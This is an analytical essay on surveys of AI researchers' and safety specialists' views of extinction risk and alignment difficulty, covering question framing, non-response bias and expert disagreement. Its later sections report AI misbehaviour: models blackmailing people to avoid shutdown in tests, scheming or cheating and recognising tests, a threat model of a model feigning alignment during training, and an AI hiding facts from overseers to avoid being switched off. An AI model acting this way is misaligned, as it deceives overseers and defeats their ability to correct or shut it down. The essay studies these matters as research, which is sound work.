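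Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%, and the mean was about three points higher. With samples of this size, a gap in the means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when the groups were much smaller.

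One explanation is that naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one that includes it. Another is that some respondents misread the question, which was about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction. They may have taken it to mean "if people can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" That is P(catastrophe, given failure), which is only one part of P(doom). A respondent who read it that way and answered 10% would think humanity would probably survive a loss of control, and her overall estimate would be well below 10%.

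The pattern of answers suggests that the control version's 10% median should not be quoted as the field's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, even though that version is the extinction question closest to the subject of alignment. It is safer to say that the typical answer was between 5% and 10%, and that the questionnaire does not separate the risk from misalignment from other risks.

#### Larger effects on forecasts of dates

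Wording had a much larger effect when the AI Impacts team asked about dates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. The others gave the probability that it would exist after fixed numbers of years. Logically, answers in both formats are points on the same curve, but Grace and colleagues found that an even chance was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had already found differences between these formats in all of its prediction questions.

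The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and the same chance of being able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. They note that the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made respondents think harder about the obstacles.

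Researchers expected advanced AI in 17 years or in 34, depending on the question format, so the surveys give only a vague idea of how much time they think is left. A researcher who expects advanced AI in 17 years has much more reason than one who expects it in 34 to accept the claim that a solution to alignment will come too late.

### Percentages, odds and round numbers

The most extreme framing effect comes from a study of the general public. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5%. A follow-up survey gave participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues describe a gap of nearly six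 orders of magnitude for existential risk from AI as well.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so its results can't separate their effects. People who have to give a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, the smallest of which is 1 in 100. The lightning example may have lowered the answers. Participants in the online discussion *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued about which version produced distorted answers.

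The lower answers are not necessarily better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that percentages are awkward below 1%, but people easily misread "1 in X" figures because a bigger X can look like a bigger risk.

AI researchers may be less affected than the public. In the same online discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities.

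Grace gives several reasons for doubting that conference authors wrote "5%" when they meant something tiny:

- A respondent who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it is hard to believe that these were also attempts to express a tiny number.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers. If reflection made people realize how small the risk was, their answers should have been lower.

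The point about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but the percentage format could also influence what people believe as they answer. Someone with no settled opinion may pick 5 because it feels small on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison with people who had thought more is also weak evidence, since their worry may have led them to think more.

The 5% median is therefore quite uncertain, but comparisons between groups who answered in the same format are more trustworthy. The answers on whether Russell's problem is harder than other problems don't have this weakness, because respondents chose between phrases such as "harder" and "much harder".

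#### Many respondents at exactly 5%

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and 38% gave them at least 10%. So a fifth of respondents answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly "5". According to Grace, the answers at the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the extinction questions were also 5%.

Such a cluster makes the median very stable. Grace uses this to argue that drop-outs can't have changed the result much, because the median would still be 5% even if the least concerned respondents had left early or skipped the question. That is right, but the median can also hide real changes in opinion. It was 5% in every survey, even though the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

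Because answers cluster, it also matters whether a threshold includes the number itself. Grace and colleagues say in one place that 41% to 51% of respondents to the extinction questions gave "greater than 10%", and in another that they gave "10% or higher". Only the second can be correct for the control wording, because the median answer was exactly 10% and would have been higher if 51% had given more than 10%.

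### Objections to the AI Impacts design

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not all researchers believe. He thought that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk properly.

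In the FAQ, Grace responds to the criticism that the survey dwells on extinction. Half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example, and the direct extinction question came near the end. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, which suggests that the subject did not annoy many people enough to make them leave. In response to the criticism that the survey lacks risk analysis, she agrees that the answers are not reliable forecasts but argues that they are still useful. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can refute that. She adds that governments have to act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down.

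Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes. The three extinction wordings don't include that assumption, and slightly higher shares of respondents answered 10% or more to them, so the assumption probably didn't create the result. His point about risk analysis is stronger, but it mainly counts against using the survey to estimate the risk. The survey can still show what researchers think, even if they haven't thought about the risk very carefully.

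Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. That is a fair description, but a more specific question would not necessarily produce lower estimates. The control wording produced the highest estimates of the three wordings, even though it names a cause, at least roughly.

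Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please any funder. The team also spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. This addresses the suspicion of dishonesty, but a team's own interests can influence its choice of topics even without pressure from funders. The best protection is that the team published its questions and data, so others can check them.

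O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach of asking researchers for predictions. In their view, it treats researchers as having special access to the future, hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues designed their own open-ended question partly to avoid these problems.

Grace's reply mostly compares methods. She puts the London response rate at 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts. She says the London team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not clearly explain its choice of population, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The 2026 paper answers part of this by explaining how the team selected authors and that it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box. It does not compare respondents with non-respondents.

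The paper by Grace and colleagues shows the spread of individual answers and reports that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the charge that AI Impacts hides uncertainty is only partly fair. A headline such as "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" does hide it. The open question shows what researchers think about when nobody suggests a topic, which no probability can show, but it doesn't measure how likely they find the things they did not mention.

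### How far non-response could move the results

The two teams count responses differently. The 7.6% response rate that O’Donovan and colleagues report includes everyone who started the survey, whereas AI Impacts' 15% counts people who answered at least one question. The figures are easier to compare side by side:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 18,459 | 99,516 |
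| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts excludes addresses where its messages bounced when it calculates its response rate. Including them would lower the rate slightly, to 13.8%. By any of these measures, at least four out of five researchers in each sample did not take part.

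Suppose a share *r* of the people contacted answered, and a share *p* of those who answered accept some claim. Let *q* be the unknown share of non-respondents who accept it. The true share among everyone contacted is then:

true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

The share of non-respondents who accept the claim, *q*, is unknown. If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who accept the claim, the true share is between *rp*, if no non-respondents accept it, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

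In the AI Impacts survey, 57% of respondents called Russell's problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. The response rate was 15%, so the share of all invited researchers who hold this view could be as low as about 9% (0.15 × 0.57) if no non-respondents hold it, or as high as about 94% (0.09 + 0.85) if they all do. Only a random subset of respondents saw this question, which adds sampling error but doesn't change the response rate.

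For the London result on existential risk, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.1% to 96%. The width of the range is always 1 − *r*, so inviting 100,000 people instead of 20,000 would reduce sampling error but would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

#### Assumptions that narrow the range

Nobody seriously believes that all the non-respondents think alike, so the full range is much too cautious as an estimate. It is useful because it shows how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions and not from data. The simplest assumption is a limit on how far the opinions of non-respondents differ from those of respondents:

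| Assumed difference between non-respondents and respondents | True share who think the problem is harder |
|---|---|
| No limit | 9% to 94% |
| At most 20 percentage points | 40% to 74% |
| At most 10 percentage points | 48% to 66% |
| None | 57% |

A majority of the whole population thinks the problem is harder as long as the share of non-respondents who think so is no more than about 8 points below the share of respondents. For a 75% consensus, the share of non-respondents would have to be about 21 points above that of respondents. The finding that there is no consensus is therefore much more secure than the finding that there is a majority.

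People's reasons for not answering help to judge which differences between respondents and non-respondents are plausible. Scientific American interviewed two researchers who did not take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. If everyone who didn't respond were like her, non-response would cause little bias, because this habit has little to do with one's opinion of alignment. She did suspect, however, that it leaves too many junior people in the sample. Dietterich declined because he disagreed with the questions, and people like him do cause bias because their reason for declining is connected with their opinion.

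AI Impacts tried to keep interest in the topic from affecting who responded. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid each respondent $50 to attract people without a strong interest. Of those who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything. They could see the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

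Differences like these bias a result only if the groups also have different opinions, and their opinions were mostly similar. Academics and industry researchers had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. Respondents who had graduated in Asia had a higher median, 10%, so their absence would make the survey look slightly too optimistic. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Even if their answers differed from men's by 30 points, correcting their share of the sample would move the total by about one point. These checks can't detect differences of opinion between people of the same sex, region and career stage, which is the kind Dietterich's refusal illustrates.

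Grace's most direct argument is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of a passion for AI safety, so their answers are good evidence that campaigners did not produce the headline figure. But so many respondents chose 5% that most subgroups have that median. The argument also doesn't cover the question about how hard alignment is.

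The paper's other evidence on this point is contradictory. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in another, the same group's median estimate is 5%.

For the question about difficulty, one can estimate the effect of the most obvious biases. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined to take part say why, and 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks. Grace suggests that this might describe about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents had this motive in 2023, all of them denied that the problem is harder, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share who consider it harder would be 52% instead of 57%. If the rate were two in 12, as in the 2024 replies,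 the share would be 49%.

Enthusiasm could bias the result in the other direction. Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. At most 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. If all of them called the problem harder, removing them from the sample leaves 52% of the remaining respondents giving that answer. Making both corrections brings the share to about 48%.

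These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and the true share is probably closer to 57% than to 48%. But moderate bias would be enough to remove the majority. None of the checks gives evidence that non-respondents are so much more pessimistic than respondents that the whole field would have a consensus.

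## Surveys of AI safety specialists

In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer when AI Impacts asked conference authors in 2023 about extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years.

Safety specialists know the arguments about alignment better than most AI researchers, but many of them chose this work because the risk already worried them. They also disagree with each other about how large the risk is and how hard alignment is.

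### Two surveys from 2020 and 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centers at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. He published the 44 responses in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but they named different causes:

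- **Too little research:** humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research. The median was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- **Misaligned systems:** AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Both figures are estimates of the chance that the future will be drastically worse than the best one available, not of the chance of extinction. Such a future could still be pleasant, and one respondent said they would have given a lower number for futures that are actually terrible.

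The research question is also a poor measure of difficulty. Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a world that makes a huge effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrives. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard but solvable should give a high answer, because that effort would make the difference, while someone who thinks it is impossible should give a low one. One respondent answered 26% to the research question and 66% to the other, and said one reason for the gap was that alignment might be impossible.

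Answers varied greatly by employer. On the question about misaligned systems, the five respondents from MIRI had a median of 70%, while those who named another employer had a median of 26%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his research question, but only 11 of the 19 survey respondents from those organizations (58%) did.

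A slightly older survey asked how a catastrophe would happen. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 answered. Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then to divide the probability among these scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
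| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity loses some of its influence for good |
| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans |
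| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |
| Other | Anything else |

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total.

The scenario figures show which dangers seemed most likely relative to the others, not the total risk, so a 50% share for misaligned AI does not mean a 50% chance of catastrophe from it. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk from AI at 2% and another at 80%. If both assign half of it to misalignment, the first expects a 1% risk from that source and the second a 40% risk.

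The specialists disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain").

Clarke and colleagues asked separately about the total risk but left those answers out of their published summary. The blogger Scott Alexander, who described the unpublished paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, put the median at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. One of the survey's organizers put the mean at 23%.

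This median is a third of the one Bensinger found nine months later for misaligned systems, even though the earlier question covered more ways things could go wrong, including war and misuse. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* objected that the question combined using too much AI with using too little. The reply was that the combination was reasonable but the instructions should have made this clear.

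Differences between the two samples probably affected the results. MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and about 2% in the 2020 survey. This can't be the whole explanation, since the median among Bensinger's respondents who named an employer was still 26% without MIRI staff. The answer format may also have mattered. The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers look normal, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. Some of his respondents also knew that he thought the risk was high.

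### The Summit on Existential Security in 2026

The most recent of these surveys comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who lead or shape work on existential risk. The organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. They asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

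| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% |
| Full range | 5% to 95% |
| Respondents at 70% or more | 9 of 59 (15%) |

About three-quarters of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 14% or more, so by the 75% threshold this group reached, or nearly reached, a consensus that the risk is at least 10%. But fewer than half put it at 50% or more, so most did not think catastrophe was the likely result.

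The question did not mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but their answers could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and one person wrote that most of the probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. This group's answers therefore differ from those of conference authors partly because the conference authors were asked about AI alone.

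The term "disempowerment" was also ambiguous. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance of happening and might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. These two respondents could expect the same future and give very different probabilities.

When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, the median respondent said 2033. Respondents who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as views on alignment or on how governments will respond.

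#### Who was invited

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit. The published results omit how the organizers chose the 2026 attendees and how many people received the survey, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) gives some idea of the selection method. The 2023 summit was invitation-only and had about 160 places. Eight advisers picked some of the guests, and the organizers asked about 25 other people to recommend contacts who might be less well known. Labenz and Thomson write that they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work.

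In the online comments on the 2026 results, one critic objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared a set of beliefs, given them memos by central figures in that group, and then presented their poll answers as the views of leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organizer accepted that the group was selected for its beliefs and that some people had answered after reading the memos, but thought many had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the event might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented.

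The effect of these omissions on the median is unclear, because more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised it and more academics would probably have lowered it. The omissions suggest that the survey understates how much specialists disagree.

The memos are more likely to have affected answers to the questions about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a theme that several popular memos had stressed. Respondents leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into addressing misaligned AI takeover, mainly because of those who expected advanced AI after 2032. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more money or staff.

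Like the 2023 conference authors, the attendees could think alignment is very hard without wanting more spending on it. Technical work may already receive a large share of the money. Some respondents may also have assumed that more money for one cause meant less for another, while others voted to expand everything.

### Knowledge or selection

Specialists might give higher numbers because they have studied the problem and learned that it is serious. They might also have become specialists because they already thought so.

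Selection alone can create a large gap between the views of safety specialists and those of AI researchers as a whole, even if working in safety changes nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers think the risk is grave. If 20% of the worried researchers go into safety work but only 1% of the others do, the field will have 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones. A survey would then find that 69% of safety specialists think the risk is grave, compared with 10% of all researchers.

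The 69% could also result from what researchers learned after entering the field. If 290 researchers with ordinary opinions moved into safety for unrelated reasons, and 69% became worried as they studied the subject, the survey result would be the same. Both explanations can also be true, since someone may enter the field after reading a good argument and then find better ones.

Survey results can also be skewed by who leaves the field. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If optimists leave, later surveys of safety specialists will miss them, and the median could stay high even while many people who know the field well become less worried. People who think the problem is hopeless may leave too, which would lower the median.

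There is some evidence that specialists change their minds while working on the problem. Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Concern about that scenario played a large part in creating the field, so its members were not simply repeating the belief that brought them in. But the researchers caution that respondents may only have decided that some other catastrophe would come first, which would not necessarily lower the total risk. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a program director at the British government's research funder ARIA, cut his estimate of the overall chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

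To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would have to survey the same people before they enter the field and again several years later. None of these surveys did so, though other researchers, including Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, have studied how experts' knowledge of safety relates to their opinions. Until someone runs a before-and-after survey, a high estimate among specialists is a reason to examine their arguments, but it shouldn't be treated as a more accurate version of the conference authors' estimate.

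### Two specialists at one company

Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, published essays within about two months of each other. Hubinger's was *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and Leike's was *Alignment is not solved* (2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Both think that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody has yet solved the problem of overseeing systems much smarter than people. They disagree about how reassuring the progress so far is.

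Hubinger's main evidence is a list of dangers that researchers have not yet had to face. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three kinds of misalignment would be catastrophic, and he went back to them in the essay:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What he thought in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict large amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5%, since larger models have not developed goals this way |
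| Rewards in training that bring out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Researchers have met this, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Rewards for reaching long-term goals in the world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and researchers have hardly met it |

The last danger could arise when a company trains an AI system to run a business over a long period. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any such task, so the training rewards the system for seeking them. With enough of this training, the system may develop stable long-term goals of its own. It then has a reason to behave well during training, because its developers would change those goals if it behaved badly. Once it behaves well for that reason, training that rewards only results can no longer correct it.

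He is therefore not much reassured by researchers' fixes for past failures. Models that schemed or cheated in tests often wrote their bad intentions in reasoning that people could read. He expects more capable models to hide such intentions better, and he saw early signs that models were learning to recognize tests.

Leike relies much more on measured progress. In 2025 he wrote an internal memo because he was nervous about deception and cheating in new models, but he says the memo "didn't age well". His best measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Simple fixes also worked. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at one family of failures, which included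 blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the rate of these failures in its tests fell to about zero and stayed there.

Leike concludes that models' awareness of being tested has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He is answering the objection that the models may only have learned to behave well when they are being tested. He cites Claude Opus 4.5, for which his team found and removed training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware and less misaligned. He limits his conclusion to Anthropic's models, and the evidence covers only those released by November 2025.

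Leike admits that good scores on today's models do not show that people can align superintelligence. He thinks people only need to build a trustworthy AI system that is about as good at alignment research as they are, and then have it work on aligning superintelligence. Human experts could still check the system's work because it would be in their own field.

Hubinger supports this plan too, but doubts that it is enough. Aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of the hard problems, and competition between companies might leave it too little time. A reader of Leike's essay objected that human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they think differently, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same subtle error and approve each other's work.

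Other specialists hold different views on how hard alignment is. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that more capable models are also better aligned, but that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. One critic of Hubinger argued that current systems are already evidence about the hard part, because older theories predicted that very capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, and today's models look more human than that. Another thought Hubinger was too optimistic, and that people could easily fail even if alignment were only as hard as building a steam engine. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, thinks serious investment and international coordination could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer.

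The disagreement extends beyond Anthropic. Memos written for the 2026 summit show a similar split, with some attendees calling alignment solvable and others arguing that current models are already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable systems. Nobody counted the two sides, so the essays and memos show that specialists are divided but not how many hold each view. Both also predate the public warnings of September 2026.

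### Agreement on precautions and on research

*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 responded. About 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before they deploy a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% can support these measures as easily as someone who puts it at 60%, so the result is very little evidence of how hard respondents think alignment is.

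Specialists agree much less about which research would help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often human experts agree about safety research proposals, as a first step in testing whether AI models can judge them. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

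| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 clear preferences | 77% |

The first row is the most natural measure of how often these specialists agreed about which of two proposals was better. They agreed hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve the overall figure, and it helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterward.

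The 77% figure covers pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a clear preference, meaning the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The figure is an estimate because, for many pairs, no single researcher in the other group had scored both proposals, so the team had to compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best AI model matched the preferences in the final set 60% of the time. This matters for Leike's plan because choosing good projects is part of the job he hopes to automate.

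Ten people from two organizations are a very small sample. Agreement may also have been low partly because many of the paired proposals were about equally good, since the same model wrote them all and the team had already filtered out weaker ones. Experts who disagree about two similar proposals might still agree that one line of research is far more promising than another.

In the recorded discussions, at least 37% of the researchers' disagreements had mundane causes, such as misreading a proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The largest single category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, including how well a technique would carry over to new situations and how future AI systems would behave. Hubinger and Leike also differ in their expectations about facts, and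 more careful reading will not settle that disagreement.

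## Interviews and small surveys on why researchers disagree

Hubinger and Leike disagree after years of work on alignment. Most AI researchers have given it far less thought, and the large surveys measured how worried they were but not why. A few smaller studies looked for reasons, but none has a representative sample, so they are better evidence of which reasons researchers have than of how common each reason is.

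### How researchers answered the arguments in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and added five on recommendation. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to talk, which limited the benefit of choosing at random.

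Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI system that runs a company:

- **Alignment:** highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. The owners might tell the system to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to turn that wish into a precise target.
- **Instrumental incentives:** such systems will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and this is dangerous. If the system needs human approval for its plans, it might write a memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

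Gates's team then tagged the answers in the transcripts. Many people both accepted and rejected an argument in the course of one conversation, so the result depends on how one counts them:

| Argument | People with an answer | Accepted it at some point | Accepted it and never rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 (58%) | 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 40 (44%) |

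Each argument had majority support under the generous count but not under the strict one. Both arguments also end with "and this is dangerous", so someone could agree that systems would miss their targets but still reject either argument because the misses seemed harmless.

Common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve such problems in their normal work, that testing would catch failures before release, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Some people pointed out that humans are badly aligned with each other too, and society survives. The main objections to the instrumental argument were that nobody would design a system's goals that way, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Most of these objections are forecasts about how well ordinary engineering will cope, so they are claims about difficulty that a researcher can make while fully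 understanding the alignment argument.

Other researchers doubted that people would ever build AI able to do all current human jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said it would eventually happen and 30 said it wouldn't, with some saying both. Those who thought it would never happen most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it, and they were less likely to accept the alignment argument. But many who expected advanced AI also rejected the arguments.

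Researchers' views may also have depended on their field. More than half of the researchers in computer vision and in language processing never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by pursuing rewards and often find unwanted ways to get them. Each group had only 11 to 19 members, so the difference is only weak evidence. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more citations and to work at higher-ranked universities, so the worry is hard to dismiss as a fringe opinion within this sample.

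The counts are rough because one person did most of the tagging and nobody checked all of it. The conversations also reflect opinion in 2022, when GPT-3 was the standard example of an impressive system.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

To build a questionnaire, Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections and replies, and rewrote the nine most prominent as statements that people could agree or disagree with.

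Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. The fellowship funded the study and supplied most of its safety researchers. About 10% of those emailed, 111 people, responded. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers, but these percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111. If that total is right, the sample had 57 academics, 14 people in industry and only eight safety researchers.

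The questionnaire defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
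| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
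| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The top figure, which the abstract rounds to 78%, is the one most likely to appear in a headline. It supports only the importance claim, and only a weak version of it, because a researcher can think that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophic risks and also that those risks are small and manageable. The share who agreed that researchers should be concerned and the share who agreed that the risks are overstated add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

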